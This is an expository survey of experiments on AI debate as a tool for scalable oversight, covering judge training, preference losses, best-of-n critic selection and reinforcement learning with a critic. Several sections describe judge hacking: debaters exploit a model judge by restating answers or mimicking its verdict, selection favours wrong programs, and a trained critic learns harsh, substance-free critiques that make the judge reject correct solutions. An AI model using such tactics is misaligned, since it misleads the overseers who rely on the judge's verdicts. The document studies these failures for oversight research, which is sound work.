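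To isolate the effect of the debaters' training, Radhakrishnan held the judge fixed and compared weaker debaters with stronger ones. He found no strong effect on the judge's accuracy, probably, he thought, because the models of the time were too limited. This is why the NYU group later wrote that earlier training had not significantly raised judge accuracy. Bowman summarises the results more favourably, saying that the system as a whole became better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debaters became more effective. That is also correct, but the improvement depended on teaching the judge the right answers, which is impossible for questions whose answers nobody knows. Radhakrishnan proposed a harder test for later work, training both models on some tasks and then only the debaters on a new one, with the judge frozen.

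He also measured the effect of pairing debaters of unequal skill. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, although the trained judge handled mismatches better than the untrained one. A sufficiently stronger debater could overcome any advantage the opponent had from arguing for the truth. Self-play avoids such mismatches by having the same model argue both sides.

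### A judge that stays fixed

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) finished training the judge before they began to optimize the debaters, so the judge's training data included no transcripts from the optimized debaters.

Their judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo. The standard version was badly calibrated. Its stated confidence did not match how often it was right, which matters when that confidence serves as the reward. It also tended to agree with whoever was speaking. Before the consultants were trained, it sided with them 72% of the time, although they defended the correct answer only half the time.

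Arnesen (2024), in *NYU Debate Training Update*, an earlier report on the same project, describes how easily a debater could have exploited this judge. In one test, each speech for the wrong answer began and ended by restating the question and that answer. This alone raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points. Ending the speech with a line that imitated the judge's verdict had the same effect. Neither trick worked after fine-tuning.

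The judge was fine-tuned on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, along with human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. Some of these came from Khan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4 debaters. The rest came from a 2023 NYU study in which people, mostly from the university's debate team, argued over QuALITY stories before human judges. Those judges were right 84% of the time, according to Bowman. About one in ten verdicts in the training data was wrong, so the judge learned to imitate careful but fallible people, whereas Anthropic's judge had learned from the correct answers.

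### Getting three comparisons out of one debate

The debater was a version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, adapted to read long texts. Before it was optimized to win, it was trained to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. More than three quarters of them came from GPT-4-Turbo debaters whose arguments Khan and colleagues had picked for persuasiveness by best-of-32 selection.

Each debate had two turns. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. To find out which speeches worked, Arnesen and colleagues used a procedure they call branching rollouts. In each debate, they randomly picked one side as the target. The target wrote two alternative opening speeches and the opponent wrote one, which gave two versions of the first turn. For each version, the target wrote two alternative second speeches and the opponent wrote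 one, so each debate produced four complete transcripts.

The judge read all four transcripts and gave its confidence in the target's answer. Each second speech got the score of the one transcript it appeared in, and each opening got the average of the two transcripts that contained it. One debate therefore yielded three comparisons, one between the openings and two between second speeches. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge was 80% and 60% confident after the two transcripts that began with the first opening, and 50% and 30% confident after the two that began with the second. The openings would then score 70% and 40%.

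Each comparison is between two speeches that defend the same answer at the same point in the same debate, so the model is never rewarded for being on the true side. It learns which of two defences of a given answer is more convincing. Because the training data covered both sides of every question, the model practised defending false answers exactly as much as true ones. If this training made verdicts more accurate, it must have helped the true side more.

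### A preference loss that uses the judge's confidence

Arnesen and colleagues trained the model with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model being trained writes speech y after the debate so far, x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability for the model before this stage of training. The preference that the trained model expresses for speech y₀ over speech y₁ is

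P_θ(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(β [log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The preference is high if training has raised the probability of y₀ more than that of y₁. The constant β, here 0.5, controls how far the model may drift from its starting point.

Standard DPO pushes this preference towards 1 for whichever speech did better, so a pair that the judge found almost equally convincing counts as much as a pair with a clear winner. Arnesen and colleagues replaced the fixed target of 1 with one that depends on the judge's confidence:

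P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γ r(y₀) − γ r(y₁)).

Here r(y) is the score from the branching rollouts and γ sets how sharply the target responds to a difference. With γ = 7, the value they used for debate, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 give a target of 0.89. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give 0.52, so the model learns almost nothing about which of the two to prefer. The complete loss is

L = H(P, P_θ) + α L_SFT(y_w),

where H is the cross-entropy, −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ), which is smallest when the model's preference equals the target. The second term is a small supervised loss, with α = 0.005, that encourages the model to raise the probability of the better speech, y_w. (The paper prints this term as α π_θ(y_w), which would lower that probability if minimized, but describes it as a supervised loss with the opposite effect.)

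The researchers also tried using the log-odds of the judge's confidence as the reward, as Anthropic had. Raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09 to a reward based on plain confidence, but it more than doubles the log-odds, from 2.2 to 4.6. After one round of training, the log-odds model beat a model trained with standard DPO in 71% of debates but beat the plain-confidence model in only 42%, so the researchers kept plain confidence.

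Training had two rounds, each of which added 7,512 comparisons from 1,252 questions. The second round started again from the imitation-trained model and used the comparisons from both rounds. The debaters were never told which answers were correct.

### A small gain in accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues tested checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in the final round, on 433 new questions. To measure skill, they had every checkpoint debate every other on both sides of each question. The model that had only imitated speeches had a win rate of 31% against the average debater, compared with 67% for the fully trained model. The fully trained model won 82.5% of the debates between the two.

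When each checkpoint debated a copy of itself, the judge was right four percentage points more often with the fully trained model than with the imitation-trained one (p < 10^−6). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this a modest improvement, which seems fair, since four points on 433 questions is about 17 questions. One verdict per question from each of the two models could not produce such a small p-value, so the test probably pools many debates or checkpoints. The p-value makes it unlikely that the gain came from chance in the verdicts, but it doesn't show how much the gain would vary if someone repeated the training.

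More skilful debaters led to more accurate verdicts on both easy and hard questions, and both trends were statistically significant. Arnesen and colleagues sorted the questions by letting the imitation-trained model choose which answer to defend. They called a question easy if the model chose correctly, which it did 66% of the time, and hard if it didn't. The trend on hard questions matters more for oversight, because the debater itself would tend to get those questions wrong.

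Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge accepted the imitation-trained consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained one's about half the time. The judge's accuracy neither rose nor fell, whereas it had fallen in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from 2024, Michael says that the judge in those earlier experiments was far too easy for a consultant to exploit. Fine-tuning the judge made it much harder to exploit, which also reduced debate's apparent advantage. Judge accuracy was 22 points higher in debate than in ordinary consultancy with Khan and colleagues' model judge, and nine points higher at NYU, although the debaters differed too.

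### What the judge gains from each part of a debate

Consultancy differs from debate in several ways at once, so Arnesen and colleagues added two intermediate baselines. They call the ordinary version single consultancy.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two results. Suppose the judge is 70% confident in the correct answer after reading the case for it, and 60% confident in the wrong answer after reading the case for that one. In single consultancy, it would accept both cases and be right half the time. Averaging puts its confidence in the correct answer at (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%, so it chooses correctly. This cancels the judge's general tendency to believe whichever case it reads, so unusually strong evidence for one answer can decide the result.

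In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and gives one verdict. The transcript looks like a debate, except that neither consultant has seen what the other wrote. The same consultants wrote the speeches for all three baselines, and their training rewarded them only for winning single consultancies.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
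| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The overall figures are averages across all checkpoints. Hearing a case for each answer adds four points over single consultancy, and being able to compare the cases directly adds three more. Debate scores only two points higher than double consultancy, so most of its advantage over a lone consultant comes from seeing both sides, even without interaction between them. The exception is the hard questions, where debate leads double consultancy by almost four points. On easy questions the two are nearly equal.

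Unlike double consultants, debaters can answer each other and have trained against an opponent. To separate these two effects, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give only one speech. With one speech each, nobody can reply, and debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, so any difference must come from the training. Verdicts were equally accurate at the start, but in the second half of training every debate checkpoint produced more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint. The difference was statistically significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint.

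This is the study's best evidence that competing during training improves what a model writes, though it is not overwhelming. In the one-speech experiments, accuracy also tended to rise with the skill of the consultants, but the data were too noisy to establish a trend. The preliminary results in *NYU Debate Training Update* were less favourable to debate. They came from one-speech debates between older open models, with several amounts of training and best-of-n selection. Accuracy rose with skill almost equally in debate and double consultancy, with no significant difference between the two.

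### More quotations and less repetition

Arnesen and colleagues also found that the fully trained debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than the imitation-trained model did. The trained consultant used 70% fewer quotations than at the start, though the number varied so much that the decline was barely significant. Although it was instructed to present new material in its second speech, 98% of what it quoted there had already appeared in its first.

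Their suggested explanation is that debaters gain nothing from shallow tactics when they face an opponent. An unsupported assertion may persuade the judge when it stands alone, but it looks weak next to a speech full of evidence. A trick such as repetition also works equally well for either answer, so learning it cannot help the judge find the correct one.

The researchers also tested whether the models had learned to persuade in general or only to persuade the judge they trained against. They had GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, judge the same models. The win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned quirks of their training judge. The debaters' high correlation is evidence against judge hacking as the main source of their improvement. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share weaknesses,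 and the test compares only win rates, so it does not show that GPT-4o's judgments also became more accurate.

The number of quoted words is a crude measure of evidence. Arnesen and colleagues print debates on two randomly chosen questions, one of which is about a narrator who is about to propose to his girlfriend. The debaters argue over whether he wants to ask her to marry him forever or to live with him for a while. Llama-3-8B without any debate training addresses the judge with "Ladies and gentlemen" and quotes nothing. The imitation-trained model quotes the story but fills much of its space with the same few sentences. The fully trained model quotes far more, including lines from the narrator's rehearsed proposals that clearly describe a temporary arrangement. It also pads its case for "forever" with a long, irrelevant passage from the story in which the narrator kicks a broken elevator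 door.

The opposing copy, which defends the temporary arrangement, claims in its opening speech that its opponent's quotation is not in the text, although it has not yet seen any quotation from its opponent. After reading the opponent's speech, it repeats the charge against a line that the program has marked as verified, then quotes the same line itself. This false accusation came from the side that the story supports, and the judge could dismiss it by looking at the verification mark.

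Anthropic's results fit the idea that quotations account for much of the gain at NYU. Radhakrishnan found that the amount of quoted material in Anthropic's debates stayed roughly constant during training, and the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects also differed in model, training method and length of debate.

### Why replies made so little difference

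In theory, a lie loses a debate because the opponent exposes it. The NYU debaters could do this only in their second speeches, yet the judge was just as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech ones. Double consultancy and debate also produced similar results, which suggests that refutation added little. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation does not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions, even though some speeches look like refutations.

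They suggest that the debaters may not be refuting each other in any meaningful way, or that the judge may not benefit when they do. The printed debates make the first explanation plausible, since a false complaint about a quotation refutes nothing. The second occurred in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' logic puzzles, where judges overlooked correct objections. Average accuracy also cannot rule out a third possibility, that second speeches help the true side in some debates and the false side in about as many others.

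Debaters have little need for refutation in reading comprehension. When a single line settles the question, the side it favours can quote it in the opening speech, and a program has already confirmed that the quote is genuine. The judge then compares evidence, and the competition rewards whoever finds the best line. That skill is useful, but Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters narrow a disagreement step by step. A proof or a scientific argument often has no single line that settles the matter.

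Longer debates on the same stories would not solve this problem. In the recorded version of his talk, Bowman points out that debaters quote from the story in every turn, so a very long debate would quote all of it. The judge could then read the story and ignore the arguments. The task therefore leaves little room for obfuscated arguments, which hide a flaw among many steps. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might still find such strategies, and that hiding the story from the judge may be a poor substitute for a real difference in reasoning ability.

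### Honest and dishonest debaters

Arnesen and colleagues combine both sides in their figures for quotations, repetition and win rates, so readers cannot compare the tactics of debaters defending true answers with those of debaters defending false ones. The rise in quoted words could have come mainly from honest debaters finding proof, or equally from both sides quoting whatever they could. The only indication of a difference is that judge accuracy rose by four points, which means training helped the true side slightly more. The false side still won 23% of debates on average.

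In the Anthropic project, Radhakrishnan calculated separate ratings for the two sides, and Bowman reports that the dishonest debater also became more effective. Between them, they tie only one tactic specifically to false answers, the opening that concedes the correct answer's appeal before rejecting it. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and judged that the debater was learning to find the best case and the best evidence for its assigned answer, which would help either side.

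In one of his sample transcripts, a debater supports a false answer with real evidence. In the story, Dan takes another character, Blote, somewhere in a flying machine, and the question is whether they arrive at a time-machine factory or a prison. The debater for the factory quotes Dan finding a firm called "Time, Incorporated" in the directory, and Blote exclaiming on arrival that this must be the assembly area. The program verified both quotations, but Dan is deceiving Blote, and the correct answer is the prison. The honest debater says that Dan was only pretending, and quotes a passage in which the machine passes through a barred door at a place where people "do time". The program marked this quotation as unverified, which could happen because of a small copying error.

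The false case is misleading, although it contains no invented quotations. It is not an obfuscated argument, because an equally able opponent recognized the deception without reading the case. The danger was that the judge would discount the decisive passage because of its label. Neither project systematically tested whether an honest opponent could refute the arguments that won for the false side.

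Training a model to win debates might teach it to manipulate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael responds that one has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation, and on a judge who accepts only arguments made in good faith. The NYU results give little support to the first safeguard, because the other debater's objections had no measurable effect on accuracy. Protection for the judge in those experiments more likely came from the verified quotations, the second case to compare, and the fine-tuning that had removed its best-known weaknesses.

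Michael also points out that the goal is more accurate models, but so far only the supervisor has become more accurate. The imitation-trained model chose the correct answer on 66% of the questions when it could pick a side, and Arnesen and colleagues do not report this figure for the model after it had learned to win.

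## Selecting proposals and critiques together when the model chooses its own answer

Arcadia Alignment measured how debate affects the proposer's answers, whereas the reading-comprehension experiments measured its effect on the judge's verdicts. In Arcadia's experiments, the proposer writes its own solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge can see the whole problem. The experiments use best-of-n selection on both players as a substitute for self-play. Selecting the solutions the judge liked best sometimes led to worse solutions, and adding a critic counteracted this. Making the critic more persuasive brought no measurable further gain.

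### Best-of-n selection for two players

Khan and colleagues had scored each argument against a stock reply. Arcadia Alignment's procedure scores each solution against actual critiques:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution, and in debates with a rebuttal round the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge reads every complete exchange and says whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
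3. If there are rebuttals, each critique gets the average score that results when the proposer draws r rebuttals and keeps the highest-scoring one.
4. Each solution gets the average score that results when the critic draws m critiques and keeps the lowest-scoring one.
5. The proposer draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score from step 4.

In symbols, let J(a, c) be the judge's score for solution a after critique c, and let q_m(c|a) be the chance that the critic ends up using c. The value of the solution is then

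V_m(a) = Σ_c q_m(c|a) J(a, c).

Proposer accuracy is the total chance that step 5 picks a correct solution. The chances in steps 3 to 5 come from the formula for ordinary best-of-n selection, with the ranking reversed for the critic. As n and m grow, the proposer increasingly picks the solution that scores highest after the strongest critique against it. When m = 1, the critic is unoptimized and all 50 critiques count equally.

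The researchers can vary n and m separately without drawing new samples, but creating the pool with rebuttals takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question, which cost about $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge added about $3.

A tree with two solutions and two critiques of each is small enough to work by hand. The scores are invented.

| Judge's score for the solution | Wrong solution | Correct solution |
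|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| After the weaker critique | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After the stronger critique | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average with a random critique (m = 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average with the better of two draws (m = 2) | 0.35 | 0.425 |

If the proposer draws twice with replacement and keeps the higher-scoring solution, it keeps the favourite three times out of four. Without a critic, the favourite is the wrong solution, so accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for a random pick, while the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.825. This is a small example of judge hacking, because the proposer wins more often by choosing the wrong solution.

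A random critique doesn't help here, since the wrong solution still leads by 0.50 to 0.45. When the critic also draws twice, it uses its stronger critique three times out of four. The wrong solution then scores 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35, and the correct one scores 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.425. The correct solution now leads, and the proposer's accuracy rises to 75%. If the critic always used its stronger critique, the correct solution would lead by 0.40 to 0.20.

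### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its hidden reasoning switched off to save money. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, which gave its verdict in a single token. The 28 questions came from three benchmarks whose answers a program can check. LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems with hidden tests. ARC-AGI-1 has puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. miniF2F-Lean has theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts, so that selection could improve accuracy.

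Without a critic, the effect of selection depended on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, selecting the judge's highest-rated solutions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell as the number of samples to choose from increased from one to 20, while the proposer's win rate rose. The judge evidently scored some wrong programs higher than correct ones, so the wrong programs were selected.

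Adding a critic round lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, and it reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. The critic had to attack every solution, so its verdict gave no information about which solutions were wrong. The benefit had to come from the content of the attacks, which on average did more damage to wrong solutions than to correct ones.

A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, where the best results came close to the maximum possible. On Lean, it lowered accuracy and increased the win rate. Arcadia Alignment doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the proposer had to defend its proof whether or not it worked, and the judge couldn't run Lean. If the critic says a lemma doesn't exist and the proposer insists it does, the judge can only guess, whereas a counterexample to a program is easier to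 follow by hand.

Critiques and rebuttals add text, which might help on its own. As a control, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest combined critique and rebuttal. This raised its initial accuracy on all three tasks, but on two of them selection against the judge alone still led to overfitting. Debate did better than longer thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but worse on Lean, where a developer would do better to use the extra tokens for thinking.

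The general pattern held with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with two other open judges. It also held on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some but not all of 50 attempts.

### Why a stronger critic made no measurable difference

Proposer accuracy barely changed on any of the three tasks when the critic chose the best of ten critiques instead of a random one. Optimizing the rebuttals made no clear difference either. The theory of debate suggests that better critiques should have a larger effect, because the proposer is supposed to improve by having to defend its answer against an opponent who is trying to win.

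On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, optimizing the critic had a noisy or slightly negative effect. With rebuttals, it seemed to help a little once the proposer was strongly optimized. The researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, solutions and critiques and recalculated the difference, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to tell whether this gain was real.

Arcadia Alignment gives several reasons why its method could miss a small benefit. When the proposer chooses between only two solutions, even a perfect critic can do little, because both may be wrong. Mild selection of critiques hardly changes the solutions' ranking. Stronger selection can change it more, but makes the estimate noisier because it uses only a few critiques from the pool. The questions may also have been too easy, since a plain critic already prevented most of the overfitting. A stronger critic might matter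 only once the proposer has learned to beat the plain one.

The unoptimized critic also benefited from averaging, because each solution's value was its mean score over 50 critiques and a few unlucky ones hardly affected it. A follow-up analysis in the discussion under Arcadia Alignment's post separated the effect of averaging from that of adversarial selection. It used the same number of critiques in two ways, either averaging their scores or keeping only the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, but selecting the most damaging critique added very little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

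In the invented tree, this would happen if the weaker critique lowered the wrong solution's score to 0.60 instead of 0.80. The average after a random critique would then be 0.40, below the correct solution's 0.45, so the unoptimized critic would reverse the choice by itself.

### What the persuasive critiques contained

The effect also varied between questions, and optimizing the critic raised accuracy on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to numerical counterexamples, which are the easiest way to convince the judge that a program is wrong and which the critic can only just calculate.

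In one of its examples, a program must compute the expected number of steps for a random walker, starting at the centre of a tree with N arms of length M, to visit every point. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from a single sample answer. Both critiques tested the formula on two arms of length one, for which it gives 6. In the weaker critique, the critic also calculated 6 and called the match accidental, and the judge's score for the program stayed at 0.59. In the stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the score fell to 0.

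Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5. The walker reaches one end in one step. Each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so it needs two attempts on average, and 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The formula fails in this case, but both critics miscalculated, and selection favoured the one whose mistake contradicted the program. A similar mistake about a correct program could have been just as persuasive to the judge. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but it shows that a more persuasive critique can reach the right conclusion without being more accurate.

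On another question, optimizing the critic hurt. The wrong program looked for the cheapest mix of two machines with a search method that works only if the cost has a single low point. The critique was right that rounding could break this assumption, but it included no input on which the program failed. Its first example listed the costs of three options as 9, 7 and 8, when they are actually 9, 10 and 8. The correct figures would have proved that the cost can have more than one low point, though the program would still have found the minimum.

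This critic had found a real flaw but could not demonstrate it, which comes close to an obfuscated argument. However, it had no hidden reasoning, so it had to do its arithmetic where the judge could see it. Arcadia Alignment notes that critics in this position often raised several false alarms before finding a real error, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could reason privately or run the program might have demonstrated the flaw easily.

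### From selection to training

Arcadia Alignment argues that a protocol must pass this test to be worth training with, but that passing doesn't guarantee success in training. It considers the selection pressure strong enough to be informative, because selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and in some settings already produced overfitting. It also cites earlier research on reward models, in which best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning produced similar curves of accuracy against win rate, but reinforcement learning reached higher win rates. The slope of the curve may therefore matter more than the accuracy reached. Some of the curves with a critic were beginning to bend downwards, so longer optimization might bring back the overfitting that the critic had prevented.

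Because the method selects separately for each question, it can't show whether a critic in training would learn an attack that works on this judge across questions. The judge also gives its verdict in one token, whereas in realistic training it would reason first. The method needs finely graded scores, and many solutions would tie at five out of five if a reasoning judge gave five verdicts on each. In a check on one task, LiveCodeBench, the researchers let the judge reason and sampled it eight times per transcript. The only notable change was higher accuracy without a critic, so the one-token format probably exaggerates the harm from selecting against the judge alone. Apart from that, the conclusions held. The researchers didn't test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

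### When an untrained critic helps the judge

A plain critic accounted for nearly all of the gain in these experiments, so it matters what makes a critic useful. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), compares pairs of models in which a stronger model plays both debaters and a weaker one judges. The researchers didn't train the models or select their arguments. The critic reasons about the solution and may agree with it, and both debaters can read that reasoning. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer argues to the judge for its own answer and no critic replies.

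They measured judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing wrong ones. For each verdict, accept or reject, precision P is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall R is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

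The researchers first tested five pairings on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of them. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code shrank to about seven points. The researchers later added three pairings on mathematics, and debate also improved on the full baseline in two of them.

| Debater / judge | Task | Baseline, opening speech only | Baseline, all speeches | Full debate | Accuracy gain over full baseline (points) |
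|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
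| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well after reading only the proposer's opening speech as after a full debate. It appeared to gain from debate only because the baseline included further one-sided speeches, which misled it. On code and puzzles, the three pairs that improved beat both versions of the baseline.

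A reader objected that macro-F1 favours debate, because a judge that accepts and rejects in balanced proportions scores higher even when it guesses. Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same acceptance rates would differ by only about one point, compared with the observed 14. Plain accuracy improves less than macro-F1, but its gains are statistically significant in the same five pairings.

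Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. That is valuable for training, since accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer for it.

Debate helped only when the critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could after reading only the proposer's opening. In the original experiments, the critics in the two pairs without gains had no such advantage. All the models, including those in these two pairs, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that gap alone isn't enough to make debate work.

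The judge also had to check the critic's claims, not just summarize them. A review of transcripts from the original five pairings measured how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own. After a full debate, the share was at least 91% in the three successful pairs. For gpt-oss, it fell from 82% in the baseline to 31% in debates, and for the smaller Qwen pair from 67% to 53%. This may also help explain why, in most settings in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate brought weaker model judges no gains comparable to people's.

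Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution independently. In every pair, the critic and judge also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

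Rebuttals did not help with the more capable pairs, although they had helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's tasks. The critic's instructions may explain the difference. A critic that must attack correct solutions raises more false objections for the proposer to correct than one that is allowed to agree.

The same freedom limits what the study can show about adversarial debate. The reader who questioned macro-F1 called the design a scaffolded grader, meaning a judge with an assistant, and the researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial. They propose to train it with opposing rewards when the debaters disagree, no reward when both agree on a correct answer, and a penalty for both when they agree on a wrong one. Applying that penalty requires a way to detect an error that neither debater has pointed out. If training instead rewards the critic whenever the proposer loses, a judge that usually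 follows the critic will be easy to mislead.

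## Reinforcement learning with a critic: better answers and a misled judge

Best-of-n selection could not show whether a critic in training would learn a trick that fools the judge on every question. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic against each other with reinforcement learning. The critic learned such a trick, persuading the judge to reject correct solutions by criticising them harshly and without substance. The proposer's solutions still kept improving.

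### The game and the training

The questions came from the two hardest levels, four and five, of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, played both proposer and critic. In the two-turn game, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge decided whether the solution was valid. The four-turn game added a rebuttal by the proposer and a final statement by the critic. Each player also reasoned privately before its first turn. Each piece of text, private or public, was limited to 768 tokens, or about 550 words of ordinary English.

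Wells and colleagues preferred this design to one in which both debaters propose a solution and argue over which is better. Without assigned sides, debaters often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about details. Requiring a critic to find fault guarantees a disagreement, even when the solution is good.

Each training step used 64 questions and ran eight debates on each, which makes 512 debates. The judge's verdict gave the proposer a reward, and whatever the proposer gained the critic lost. To decide which solutions to reinforce, the researchers compared the proposer's eight rewards on the same question. If these are r₁ to r₈, the advantage of solution i is

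A_i = r_i − (r₁ + … + r₈)/8.

The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The critic's eight rewards formed a separate group, so the update compared critiques only with other critiques. Wells and colleagues estimate that a step cost about $2.50 and a run of 100 steps about $250. Arcadia Alignment paid twice as much as that run for a single question with a more expensive model.

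They also trained the proposer without a critic in two ways, using either the judge's verdicts alone (a baseline they call consultancy) or verifiable rewards. They expected consultancy to give the smallest improvement, because a weak judge's verdicts are noisy and exploitable, and verifiable rewards to give the largest. Debate would be useful if it did much better than consultancy and came close to verifiable rewards.

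### Better solutions, from one run of each kind

With the weak judge, Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the proposer's accuracy on new questions rose in every run. In both debate games, accuracy ended between that of the judge-only baseline and that of verifiable-reward training, as the researchers had expected. This is the first training experiment described so far to show that debate improves the answers a model chooses for itself. The NYU group had measured only the judge's verdicts.

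When Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct also served as judge, the curves no longer separated clearly. This judge could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so its verdicts were nearly as good a reward as the answer key, and a critic could add little.

The order of the curves with the weak judge comes from a single random seed, with one run of each kind. Reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between runs, so another set might put debate closer to the baseline or further from it. Wells and colleagues say their other experiments agreed with this one, but they had not yet done a larger analysis.

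They also acknowledge that they were partly aiming for a positive result. Before training, they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the judge-only baseline prompts. Elsewhere in the post, they suggest that the effect of the starting prompts may fade in very long training but could be particularly important in small experiments. This experiment was small, so better prompts may account for part of debate's lead.

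There was also no comparison run in which only the proposer learned and the critic stayed as it was at the start. Arcadia Alignment had found that a plain critic improved the selected solutions about as much as an optimized one. If the same holds in training, the proposer would have improved just from having a critic, and training the critic would only have misled the judge.

Kenton and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind in 2026, object to the choice of questions. The Qwen model had nearly mastered both solving MATH problems and judging solutions before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit makes the rise in accuracy harder to interpret, because a model that knows how to solve a problem but runs out of tokens before answering can improve just by learning to be brief. That isn't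 the kind of improvement needed to oversee very capable systems. Still, all the runs had the same limit, so it does not by itself explain why debate did better than the judge-only baseline.

### Correct solutions that the judge rejected

In the four-turn game with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 steps. Nearly all of the fall came from correct solutions that the judge now rejected. The decline was slower and milder with the Qwen judge.

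Judge hacking usually involves a proposer with no opponent, which is rewarded when the judge accepts wrong answers, but here the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects correct ones. When most of the proposer's solutions are correct, this kind of hacking can sharply lower the share of correct verdicts. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that rejects all of them gives only ten correct verdicts.

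Wells and colleagues read transcripts to find out how the critic did it, and published the debates on 20 random questions at six points in training. They found two tactics. In the first, which they call a spurious critique, the critic condemns every solution in strong, repetitive language, whether or not it contains an error. The critic would say that a solution was incomplete, did not meet the standard of a complete proof, and was "not sufficient as a proof".

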